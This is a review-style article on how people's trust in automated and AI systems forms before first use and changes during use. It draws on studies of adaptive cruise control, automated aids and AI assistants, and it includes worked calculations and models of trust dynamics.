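# Initial and dynamic learned trust in automated and AI systems

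## What are initial and dynamic learned trust?

In human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, initial learned trust is the opinion a person has of an automated system before using it. Dynamic learned trust is that opinion as the person revises it during use, while watching the system succeed and fail. Both concern a particular system, unlike a person's general tendency to trust machines. Researchers have studied them in plant operators and drivers, and more recently in people who meet robots or take advice from AI systems.

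Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a constant distance from the car ahead, but its sensors have limits, so the driver must sometimes take over. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had fifteen drivers who had never used such a system read the owner's manual and then drive the same route with it ten times within two months. Trust rose steeply at first and levelled off after the fifth session, when a driver had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours. Although the drivers had all read about the system's limits, the limits they never met on the road tended to disappear from their mental model of it. Fifteen people on one route provide limited evidence for the exact shape of the curve, but the sequence is typical. People form an expectation from reading, revise it quickly through use, and then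 their trust levels off.

### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. A driver who lets cruise control do the braking in dense traffic, for example, is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the system on or accepting its answer. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) measured trust and reliance separately. Participants classified images alone in one session and with mock AI advice in another. They rated how much they trusted the advice on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, the study counted how often they followed advice that contradicted the classification they had already made alone.

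Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator under very heavy workload is likely to rely on an assistant without trusting it, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). Similarly, a tired driver may leave the cruise control on despite having a low opinion of it. People also sometimes use a system they doubt to learn how it behaves, and accept worse results while they do. A record of when the system was on is therefore weak evidence of the driver's attitude unless one also knows the circumstances.

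Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is correct. In *The Interaction Gap*, a driving-simulator study by Hunter, Konishi and colleagues, each drive had ten intersections. A car that stopped smoothly at eight and braked abruptly at two counted as 80% reliable. Perceived reliability is a person's estimate of that share. Someone who estimates 95% for the same car overestimates its reliability by 15 percentage points.

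Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust. Overtrust can lead people to rely on the system where they should not, and too little trust can lead them to reject a system that would have helped. Calibration is harder to quantify than the error in an estimate of reliability, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 and a reliability of 80% have no common unit. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, observe that researchers on automated driving more often judge calibration case by case than calculate it.

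### Three layers of trust

The terms "initial learned" and "dynamic learned" come from a review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), *Trust in automation*. It covered 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. Hoff and Bashir included only experiments in which people interacted with an automated system to reach a goal. They accepted measures of trust-related behaviour as well as of trust, so some of the evidence behind their model is, strictly speaking, about reliance.

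They sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers: dispositional, situational and learned. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the system, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, both external, such as task difficulty, and internal, such as mood and self-confidence.

Learned trust is what a person has come to think of one particular system. Initial learned trust forms before the person uses the system, and dynamic learned trust forms during use. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, a paper on AI tools that restructure program code, lists three sources of initial learned trust: experience with similar systems, brand reputation and knowledge of the technology. For the cruise-control driver, these would mean the manual, what friends have said, and perhaps years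 with an older kind of cruise control. Dynamic learned trust depends on how the system performs during use and, as Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, on its features, such as the clarity of its feedback. Merritt and Ilgen had earlier made a similar distinction between dispositional and history-based trust.

The distinction between initial and dynamic learned trust depends on when information reaches the user, and it doesn't quite match the distinction between hearsay and performance. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) sorts the cues that people use into five categories: reputation, purpose, process, performance and appearance. A cue about performance can easily arrive before the first use. For example, an accuracy figure in a brochure contributes to initial learned trust, even though it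 concerns the same performance that the user will later see directly.

Another criticism of the model, from Walker and colleagues, is that it does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, which leads researchers to use the two terms interchangeably. For example, a driver's trust while overtaking in the rain is situational, but dynamic learned trust develops from such episodes. Walker and colleagues prefer a coarser division into expectations, which cover dispositional and initial learned trust, and calibration, which covers everything that comes from experience with the system in particular situations. Their division keeps the distinction between trust before and during use, but gives less weight to the model's other distinctions.

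### How trust decides what the user sees

Borg uses Hoff and Bashir's model to describe a loop in which trust and experience affect each other. A person's existing beliefs shape their first strategy for relying on the system. How they rely on it affects how well the work goes. They watch the results and revise their trust, which changes how they rely on the system next time. The last three steps then repeat.

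Users therefore partly choose their own evidence about a system. A driver who uses cruise control only on empty, straight motorways will see it work faultlessly for a long time but learn nothing about how it handles bends or heavy rain. For this reason, Walker and colleagues argue for measuring experience by the number of different situations a driver has met rather than by hours or kilometres.

People who do not trust a system are unlikely to use it, and Lee and See argue that they may then learn too little about it for their trust to grow. A small difference in initial trust can therefore become a large one. Suppose two operators start with nearly the same trust, but one narrowly decides to use the automation and the other narrowly decides against it. The first sees it work and comes to trust it more, while the second keeps to manual control and may come to trust it less.

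A simple calculation shows why this produces a bias and not just a spread of opinions. Suppose an assistant is right in 80% of cases, each new user tries it twice and gives it up for good if it is wrong both times, and each user's estimate of its accuracy equals the share of right answers they have seen. Then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of users see two errors and leave with an estimate of zero, which is never corrected. Another 64% see two right answers and start with an estimate of 100%, which is too high, but they keep using the assistant and their estimates fall to about 80% as they see errors. Once everyone who stayed has seen many cases, the average estimate across all users is 0.96 × 80% + 0.04 × 0% = 76.8%, so the group underrates the assistant even though nobody misread what they saw.

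Researchers who study learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Earlier theory dealt with people who stop trying the option altogether, as in the example. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the result to people who just try it less often after a bad impression. This is probably more common with everyday software, where a disappointed user tends to keep the tool but use it less often.

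The trap is stronger when people cannot watch the system without relying on it. Lee and See contrast automation that highlights possible targets on a display with automation that runs a pump. An operator can ignore the highlighted targets and still check them against the raw data, but once the operator runs the pump by hand, the automatic controller does nothing that anyone could observe. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover after such a controller becomes more reliable. Similarly, when cruise control is off, the driver cannot see how it would have braked.

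High trust can also distort the evidence people get about a system, because they may monitor it less often and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults they don't notice. Users also learn nothing from relying on a system unless they eventually see the outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Reliance tended to be high from the first conversations and fell only when people had evidence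 of errors.

### Where initial trust ends and dynamic trust begins

The definitions assume that use begins at a clear moment. If a driver reads the manual on Monday and first uses the system on Tuesday, that first use is the moment when, according to Walker and colleagues, initial and dynamic learned trust coincide. In other cases, the start of use is less clear.

A person who watches a demonstration from the passenger seat has seen the system perform but has not used it. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* bases initial trust on indirect experience, such as information from other people, and later trust on direct contact, so the passenger falls somewhere in between. Miller and colleagues had a humanoid household robot approach their participants twice. Participants indicated what distance felt comfortable and how much they trusted the robot, but did not operate it. Miller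 and colleagues still count the approach as interaction, and so as a source of dynamic learned trust. If "use" means relying on the system for some purpose of one's own, the demonstration belongs to initial learned trust, even though it already supplies observed outcomes. This matters for modeling the process because a model starts from a prior, the estimate of reliability that a person holds before the first observed outcome. The passenger holds this prior before the demonstration, but their initial learned trust, by the definition above, comes after it.

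Definitions differ on whether a person who returns for a second session a week later has initial trust again. Hunter and colleagues call trust after such a gap initial and trust within a session dynamic, so the same person has a new initial trust each time they return. Manchon and colleagues likewise describe initial learned trust as changing after each interaction, once the person has taken in the new experience. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) instead distinguishes initial trust before any experience, short-term trust from the first interaction and long-term trust from long use, so initial trust occurs only once.

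Hunter and colleagues also tried to measure how a gap between sessions affects trust. Twenty-five people monitored a simulated self-driving car in two sessions a week apart. Trust rose during the first session for 17 of them, and 12 of those came back with less trust than they had left with. It fell for seven, six of whom came back with more. The correlation between the change during the first session and the change over the gap was −0.57, and the researchers conclude that people partly "forget" what they have learned, so their trust moves back towards its starting level. This may well be true, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score at the end of the first session is added in one change and subtracted in the other. If each person's trust had never really changed and the three scores differed only by independent random error of the same size, the expected correlation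 would still be −0.5. Hunter and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hartwich and others with an eight-week gap that found no significant change, though the cars in that study never made an error.

When a familiar product gets a new version, it is unclear what counts as "the system" and what counts as "before" using it. Someone who has used version 3 for a year and installs version 4 has, strictly speaking, no experience with version 4, so their opinion of version 3 counts as experience with a similar system and contributes to initial learned trust. But to the user, it probably feels like the same product. Borg notes that a bad early impression of an AI coding assistant can persist across several later releases, even when these are better. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that AI systems that keep a memory of their users change their behaviour over time in response to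 the user. No release number marks these changes, which makes the boundary even less clear. A similar question arises when one assistant handles several tasks, as in the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

In all of these cases, what a person learns in one session becomes part of what they bring to the next. For a series of sessions with the same system one can write:

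trust at the start of session *n* + 1 = trust at the end of session *n* + change during the gap

The left side is initial learned trust for session *n* + 1. The first term on the right is dynamic learned trust from session *n*. The last term covers forgetting and anything the person reads or hears between sessions. Nothing in the equation marks a particular session as the beginning, so the observer has to choose one.

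That choice is easy to overlook in practice. Manchon and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the initial learned trust of 61 drivers before their first drive in a simulated highly automated car. Only nine of them said they knew nothing about such automation, and the questionnaire included statements such as "I would feel safe in an automated vehicle", which concern automated cars in general as much as the one in the simulator. After a five-minute training drive, the participants answered another trust question, which served as the baseline for the experiment, so even this study has two plausible starting points. The starting point also matters for the cruise-control drivers studied by Beggiato and colleagues. A researcher who first met one of them at the sixth session and gave out a questionnaire before the drive would record the answers as initial learned trust, while a colleague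 who had followed that driver since the day with the manual would record them as dynamic learned trust.

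## What does trust rest on before the first use?

People who have never used a system base their opinion of it on what others say about the system and its maker, on the kind of system it seems to be, and on their general attitude to machines. Someone about to ride in a driverless shuttle for the first time may own a car by the same manufacturer, may have taken driverless airport trains for years, and may be more or less inclined to trust machines. All of this affects how they feel about getting in, although none of it concerns how this shuttle drives.

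Lee and See describe three processes by which people come to trust a system. In the analytic process, they reason from evidence about what the system does. In the analogical process, they judge it by its category and reputation, and in the affective process, by how it makes them feel. Before the first use, they have little evidence, perhaps only a specification or an accuracy figure, so analogy and feeling matter more than they will later.

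### What people borrow from

The most detailed account of this borrowing comes from research on organisations. In 1998 McKnight, Cummings and Chervany proposed a model of how people who have just met at work come to trust each other. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, in *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, adapted it to customers who have never visited a particular website. In this version, trust in an unknown vendor starts with the customer's disposition to trust, which has two parts. Faith in humanity is the belief that people are usually honest and dependable. A trusting stance is more like a policy of treating people as reliable, which the customer follows because they expect better results, whatever their view of human nature.

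Trust can also rest on the setting rather than the vendor, which McKnight and colleagues call institution-based trust. Customers may feel safe because encryption or the law protects them (structural assurance), or because the situation looks normal and things usually go well (situational normality). Finally, trust can rest on the vendor's reputation and on endorsements from third parties. These work partly by transference, in which a customer who trusts the endorser extends some of that trust to the vendor.

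Most of this applies to automated systems too. Wang and Benbasat (2008), in *Attributions of Trust in Decision Support Technologies*, for example, extended such theories to online recommendation agents, programs that advise shoppers on what to buy. Faith in humanity is harder to apply, since a machine has no honesty to believe in. Dispositional trust in automation takes its place, perhaps along with faith in the people who built the machine. Structural assurance applies easily. In *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, Proctor (2023) tested a small self-driving pod for Jaguar Land Rover. Each participant rode alone at about 10 km/h, after a safety briefing, with a two-way radio and an emergency stop button. These precautions gave participants good reasons to get in that did not depend on how well the pod could steer.

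A system's category probably matters most when people know little else about the system. According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, workers tend to assume that a warehouse robot was designed not to hurt anyone, so they trust it immediately, even if its designers never considered workers' safety. Expectations could also differ between categories, such as medical devices and navigation apps. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, expected such differences but noted that earlier experiments had not compared domains within one study. It is hard to learn much from comparing separate experiments because the participants, the questions and the consequences of an error usually differ along with the technology.

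Surveys give some idea of who starts with more trust. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Assessing Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems*, surveyed 1,131 drivers online. Initial trust in automated vehicles varied with age, gender, years of driving, perceived risk and openness to new technology. It also varied with how well drivers understood the technology and whether they had experience with it. These correlations don't show what causes what. Understanding may make drivers more trusting, but drivers who already like the idea of automated cars are also more likely to read about them.

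McKnight and colleagues predicted that reputation and endorsements would matter only until customers had seen the website for themselves, because "experience-based knowledge readily replaces tentative assumptions." They designed an experiment with about 600 students and a website for legal advice. Students would first read a description of the site, which gave it either a good reputation or none, and either no seal of approval, a privacy seal, a seal from a lawyers' association, or both. They would rate their trust in the site before and after visiting it. The title of a later paper on the same vendor strategies, *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, indicates that the seals were ineffective. One plausible reason is that students who have never heard of the organisation behind a seal have no trust in it to transfer to the website.

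### Why initial trust can be high

Strangers often trust each other more than several theories of trust between people predict. Those theories assumed that trust starts low and grows with good experience. In a laboratory exercise called the trust game, one player may send money to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player can then return some or keep it all. First players often send money even though they know nothing about the other person. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the game draws people's attention to what they can gain by trusting, and that technology offered as a way to make a task easier does the same.

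The model by McKnight and colleagues helps to explain this because it separates trusting beliefs from trusting intentions. A trusting belief is an opinion about the other party, such as that they are competent. A trusting intention is a willingness to depend on them. Someone can be willing to depend on a system without thinking very highly of it. Suppose a person thinks an assistant will be right with probability *p*, gains *G* if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. Using it is then worthwhile on average if

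*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a right answer saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10, a person should try the assistant if they think it is right more than 25% of the time. If a wrong answer wastes four and a half hours, that threshold rises to 90%. Structural assurance raises willingness by reducing the loss *L*, as the stop button did in the pod, and can leave the expected accuracy *p* unchanged. A high willingness to use an unfamiliar system is therefore poor evidence that people expect it to be accurate.

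People might also start with more trust in a machine than in a person, because a machine's purpose is usually obvious from what it is, whereas a stranger may be able to help but not want to. Lucas and colleagues, following Lee and See, argue that people therefore trust automation more quickly than they trust other people. Once users take the machine's purpose for granted, their main remaining doubt is whether it can do the job.

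Lucas and colleagues give an example of high initial trust in early ChatGPT users, who accepted its output and only later learned that it had invented some of its references. The example is an imperfect fit because these users had already read the chatbot's answers. Fluent, detailed answers are themselves a cue to competence, so the users' trust did not come only from what they believed beforehand. They lacked feedback on whether the answers were true.

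### The perfect automation schema

In psychology, a schema is a stored pattern of expectations about a kind of thing. The perfect automation schema is the expectation that automation works almost without error. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) is the usual source for the idea. It reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

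*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* examined behaviour in an experiment with the same kind of slides. Ninety-one students judged 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance on the aid was about twice as common as under-reliance (27% versus 13%), and it was more common at every level of reliability. This would be expected from people who think highly of machines. However, the rates describe reliance during use, and the students may have accepted the aid's verdict for other reasons, such as finding the slides difficult.

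A high expectation is not enough to produce the sharp fall in trust that the schema predicts after the first error. Suppose people move their estimate of reliability a fifth of the way towards each new outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and an error as 0%. After one error, a person who expected 97% drops by 19 points and a person who expected 80% drops by 16, so the first person loses only slightly more and still has the higher estimate.

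An error lowers trust much more if people think of automation as either flawless or mediocre. Someone who is 90% sure that an aid never errs, and assumes that it is right 70% of the time if it does err, would estimate its reliability at 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97%. A single error shows that the aid is not flawless, so the estimate drops 27 points to 70%. Another person might also expect 97%, but think of the aid as a good, fallible adviser and hold this opinion as firmly as if they had already watched it 20 times. After one error, their estimate is 19.4 right answers out of 21, or about 92%, a drop of about 5 points.

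This all-or-nothing version of the schema also explains why trust might not fully return. Later successes can show that the aid is good, but not that it is flawless. Lucas and colleagues similarly describe trust in machines: after an error, a machine can regain trust by performing well, but not the blind faith people had in it at first. The all-or-nothing version also predicts that a long run of successes before the first error does not reduce the loss of trust. This is less plausible, because people probably have more than two kinds of machine in mind.

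If trust falls because people expect the system to be perfect, removing that expectation should reduce the fall. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) provides some evidence for this from automated driving, where information given before the first drive could prevent the temporary loss of trust after malfunctions.

### Evidence against the schema

The claim that people expect perfection from machines is partly a claim that they expect more of machines than of people. Proctor's summary of earlier research is that trust in automation starts higher than trust in humans and falls more after errors. More recent results conflict. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, using a simulated medical X-ray task. They told some participants that their support came from an AI, others that it came from a human expert, and others that it came from a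 human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and ranked their reliability in the same order. They forgave the AI's failures about as readily as the humans'.

These results suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they compared the machine with different people. An experimenter who compared the AI only with the novice would conclude that people favour machines, and one who compared it only with the expert would conclude the opposite. The finding that people forgave the AI and humans equally is a bigger problem for the schema, because its most distinctive prediction was that trust in machines is especially vulnerable to errors. However, "artificial intelligence" may no longer call to mind the same thing as "automation", and people may not apply a schema they learned from calculators and thermostats to software that is well known for making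 mistakes.

Faultless use also tests the schema, because a person who already expects near-perfect performance should learn little from watching it. Yet the trust of 20 people riding in Proctor's pod rose steadily over eight uneventful trips of about four minutes each. In a follow-up with only six people, who took 24 trips over three days, trust was still rising on the last day. The cruise-control drivers in the study by Beggiato and colleagues likewise gained most of their trust in the first few drives. These results don't refute the schema outright, because trust involves more than an estimate of reliability. A rider may be convinced that the pod will not crash and still need several trips to relax. But the results do show that initial trust in these vehicles was well below its maximum.

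### Why did people underestimate the vessel classifier?

The most direct conflict with the schema comes from a task in which students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated aid. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, found that participants at first underestimated the aid's reliability, whereas the schema predicts that they would overestimate it.

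These estimates were not strictly priors, because participants gave the first one after seeing the aid's first answer and learning whether it was correct. But this cannot explain much of the gap. If a person starts at 99%, uses an aid that is right 95% of the time, and moves their estimate a fifth of the way towards each outcome, their estimate after the first outcome will average 99 + 0.2 × (95 − 99) = 98.2%. If a group's first estimates of a highly reliable aid are much lower than that, either they started lower or their answers did not reflect what they believed.

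The type of system probably does not explain the contrast with Dzindolet and colleagues. In both cases, students with no particular expertise did a military detection or classification task with an aid they had never heard of. The two sets of experiments were about twenty years apart, and students' general opinion of software may have changed in that time, but nobody has tested this with the two tasks side by side.

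The wording of the questions differs more. Dzindolet and colleagues asked whether students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. In the vessel task, participants estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. A student could easily call an aid reliable and also put that probability at 80%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, this student thinks well of it but underestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The two findings are then compatible, but the word "perfect" has to be dropped from the schema, because people may expect automation to be good without expecting it to be nearly free of errors.

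The response slider may have contributed too. It started at 50% before every judgement, and Strickland (2024), in a re-analysis of data from 240 participants, mentions that this could have drawn answers towards the middle. The re-analysis excluded people who left the slider at 50% more than half the time, but not people who moved it and stopped too soon. If someone believed the aid was 95% reliable and their answer was drawn a fifth of the way towards 50%, they would report 95 − 0.2 × 45 = 86%.

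Even a slider with no starting position would produce some underestimation, because answers can't go above 100%. Suppose a person's belief is again 95%, and their answers scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, cut off at 0% and 100%. The average answer is then also about 86%, with no influence from the number 50.

In principle, people's later estimates can distinguish these explanations. A low prior should matter less as people gain experience, whereas a pull towards the middle should persist as long as the slider works the same way. In the vessel experiments, estimates moved towards the true reliability but did not fully reach it, which would fit a mixture of the two. A pull towards the middle should also make people overestimate a very poor aid. In one condition, the aid was right only 30% of the time during one phase, but this followed a phase at 90%,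 so people who were merely slow to adjust would also have overestimated it.

Strickland checked whether a systematic distortion in how people report probabilities would change the results, and found that the same models of learning still fitted best. This supports the findings about how people learn, but does not show how much they trusted the aid at the start. A better experiment would ask for an estimate before the first outcome, randomize the slider's starting position, and ask everyone the same question about an automated aid and a human one. For now, the vessel results are good evidence that people did not report near-perfect expectations, but weaker evidence that they began with a low opinion of the aid.

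### Who expects more of an AI assistant?

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment that measured people's expectations before the first outcome. In it, 240 American adults worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Before each task, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right in the next trial. They had already filled in questionnaires on their propensity to trust automation, their AI literacy and their need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard).

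Each additional point on the five-point trust-propensity scale was associated with a prior 8.4 points higher (standard error 1.44, 95% confidence interval about 5.6 to 11.3). The predicted difference between the two ends of the scale is about 34 points (4 × 8.4), though few people are likely to be at either end. When the analysis also included the questionnaires on AI literacy and need for cognition, the figure for trust propensity fell slightly, to 7.3. In that analysis, each point of AI literacy was associated with a prior 2.3 points higher, and each point of need for cognition with a prior 2.0 points lower, although the result for need for cognition narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

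The AI literacy questionnaire asks people to judge their own abilities, so a high score may reflect confidence and frequent use as much as knowledge. This may explain why higher scores went with more optimistic priors, even though people who know more about AI also know more about how it fails. A more optimistic prior is not necessarily less accurate. The experimenters set the assistant to be right in 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions, so a prior of 75% was far too high for the grammar items and too low for the picture questions.

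The 8.4 points also reflect more than initial learned trust. Each person gave three priors, 720 in all, and two thirds of these came after the person had already used the assistant for another task. If disposition matters most when people have seen nothing of the assistant, its effect on the first prior would be larger than this average. But people gave both answers on rating scales in the same sitting, and those who tend to choose high numbers would do so on both, which would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

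It is also unclear whether the trust-propensity questionnaire measures a disposition that existed before any experience with AI. The participants were regular users of an online platform for paid studies, and by 2026 many of them had presumably used chatbots. Those who got good results may well agree more readily that automated systems deserve trust, so their scores could partly reflect experience with similar systems.

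The experiment provides less evidence about whether people expect an AI to be better at some tasks than at others. Compared with their final estimate for the previous task, people's priors were more favourable for travel planning and picture questions than for grammar, by about 7 and 9 points respectively. People may have considered grammar the hardest of the three for an AI, but the difference could also come from how accurate the assistant had been in the previous task. It had been right 60% or 90% of the time for people moving on to grammar, and 30% or 60% of the time for people moving on to picture questions. If people went part of the way back to a middling expectation at the start of each task, their estimates would fall for grammar and rise for picture questions, even if they thought the assistant was equally good at both.

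## How do successes, failures and their order change trust during use?

In 1992, Lee and Moray published the classic experiment on how trust changes during use. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could control each one by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial.

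The plant ran well most of the time, but twice a pump stopped responding correctly. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports these faults at trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes one fault that lasted a single trial and another that lasted a whole day. The two accounts are consistent if the second fault began around trial 40 and continued.

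Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked, fell much more after a fault, and recovered over the following trials. Under the continuing fault, trust declined until operators had learned to work around it. The instructions may have strengthened this pattern, because they told participants to assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to tie their trust ratings closely to performance.

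### Inertia

Lee and Moray first tried to predict trust from the current trial alone, and then added a memory of the previous one. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the resulting model as

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

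Here *T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*, *P* is the plant's performance (output divided by input), *F* indicates whether a fault occurred, and *a* is random noise. The weights *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, while φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still directly affect it. Inertia comes mainly from φ₁, the share of the previous trust rating that carries over to the next one.

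In an example with invented numbers, φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, each faulty trial directly lowers trust by 2 points, and trust has settled at 8. After a fault that lasts one trial, trust drops to 6.0 and then recovers to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6. If the fault continues, trust falls to 6.0, 4.8, 4.1 and 3.6, and eventually settles at 3, a long-run loss of 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5 points. Inertia therefore delays both the recovery from a brief fault and the full effect of a lasting one.

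The data support this to some extent. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. If trust depended only on the latest trial, it would have returned to normal as soon as the pump worked again. In a later experiment with the plant, a similar model that combined trust with self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Because that model predicts reliance and includes each operator's own bias, these figures don't show how well the equation above predicts trust.

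Some of the inertia may also come from how people give ratings rather than from their opinions, since someone who gave a 7 a few minutes ago may give another 7 to be consistent. Inertia seems to depend on the situation too. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists checked pills with the help of an AI. Their trust ratings depended less on their earlier ratings when they saw a plot of the AI's uncertainty, probably because it gave them more information about the current case.

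Dekarske and colleagues provide another reason not to treat inertia as a constant. In their experiment, 80 people counted hidden targets in a grid, helped by automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. For one group, the searcher's ability changed from trial to trial. Adding earlier trials to the model reduced the typical error in predicting trust from 0.097 to 0.067, on a scale where 0 and 1 are a person's lowest and highest ratings. For the other group, ability stayed the same for 21 trials at a time, and the error fell from 0.062 to 0.048. But when the researchers used the second group's model to predict the first group's trust, the error was 0.094, hardly better than without earlier trials. Using the first group's model for the second group was slightly worse than leaving earlier trials out.

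Lee and Moray's equation can also predict trust above the highest possible rating, because it adds and subtracts amounts without regard to the ends of the scale. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) found that a model in which trust levels off as experience accumulates predicted people's ratings better than a model like Lee and Moray's. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) keeps linear equations but switches between several, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

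### How much do single successes and failures change trust?

Lee and Moray's experiment had only two faults in 60 trials, so it could not show much about how much a typical failure lowers trust. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a task with many more failures. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

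| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

People almost never rejected a recommendation that agreed with their own first choice, so the table leaves out those cases.

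Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes, and the consequences also affected the size of the change. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the recommendation was equally wrong in both cases. However, participants chose when to follow the aid. If they followed it mostly when they trusted it more, the drop may have been larger because they had more trust to lose. A right recommendation raised trust more when it corrected a mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed what the person already thought (1.2 points).

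The threefold difference alone does not show that people give extra weight to failures. Suppose someone's trust is their estimate of the aid's reliability, currently 74%, and they move it 5.5% of the way towards each outcome. A success is 26 points above the estimate and raises it by 1.4 points, while a failure is 74 points below and lowers it by 4.1 points. The failure has almost three times the effect at the same learning rate because it is more surprising.

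If this explanation is right, people with lower trust should find failures less surprising, so the difference between the effects of failures and successes should shrink. At a trust level of 57, a failure would have only 1.3 times the effect of a success, and at 82 it would have about 4.6 times the effect. These levels are close to the final averages for the 70% and 90% aids, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes. That counts against surprise as the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive, because with about 25 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

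By the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% reliable aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. In a regression on reliability and trust propensity, which participants had reported on a questionnaire beforehand, each percentage point of reliability was associated with 1.32 more points of final trust, and each point of propensity with 0.45 more. When trust was measured with two longer questionnaires after the experiment, the coefficients were somewhat smaller for reliability (0.77 and 1.00) and similar for propensity (0.37 and 0.39).

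Trust propensity did not significantly affect how much trust changed after each outcome. People who scored high on it probably started with more trust and kept some of that difference. But if trust moved 5.5% of the way towards each outcome, only about a tenth of the initial difference would remain after 40 trials. A tendency to choose high numbers on any rating scale could also keep their trust ratings higher.

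### Does trust recover fully?

After a failure, trust tends to return more slowly than it fell, but experimental results differ on whether it returns completely. In *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), 122 students took seven drives in a simulated automated car. Trust rose over the first three drives. In the fourth, the car met a dangerous hazard and either avoided it, asked the driver to take over, or failed to react. Trust fell after the failure and also after the takeover request, even though requesting a takeover may be the right response for a car with limited abilities. Trust rose again in the last three drives but did not reach its earlier level.

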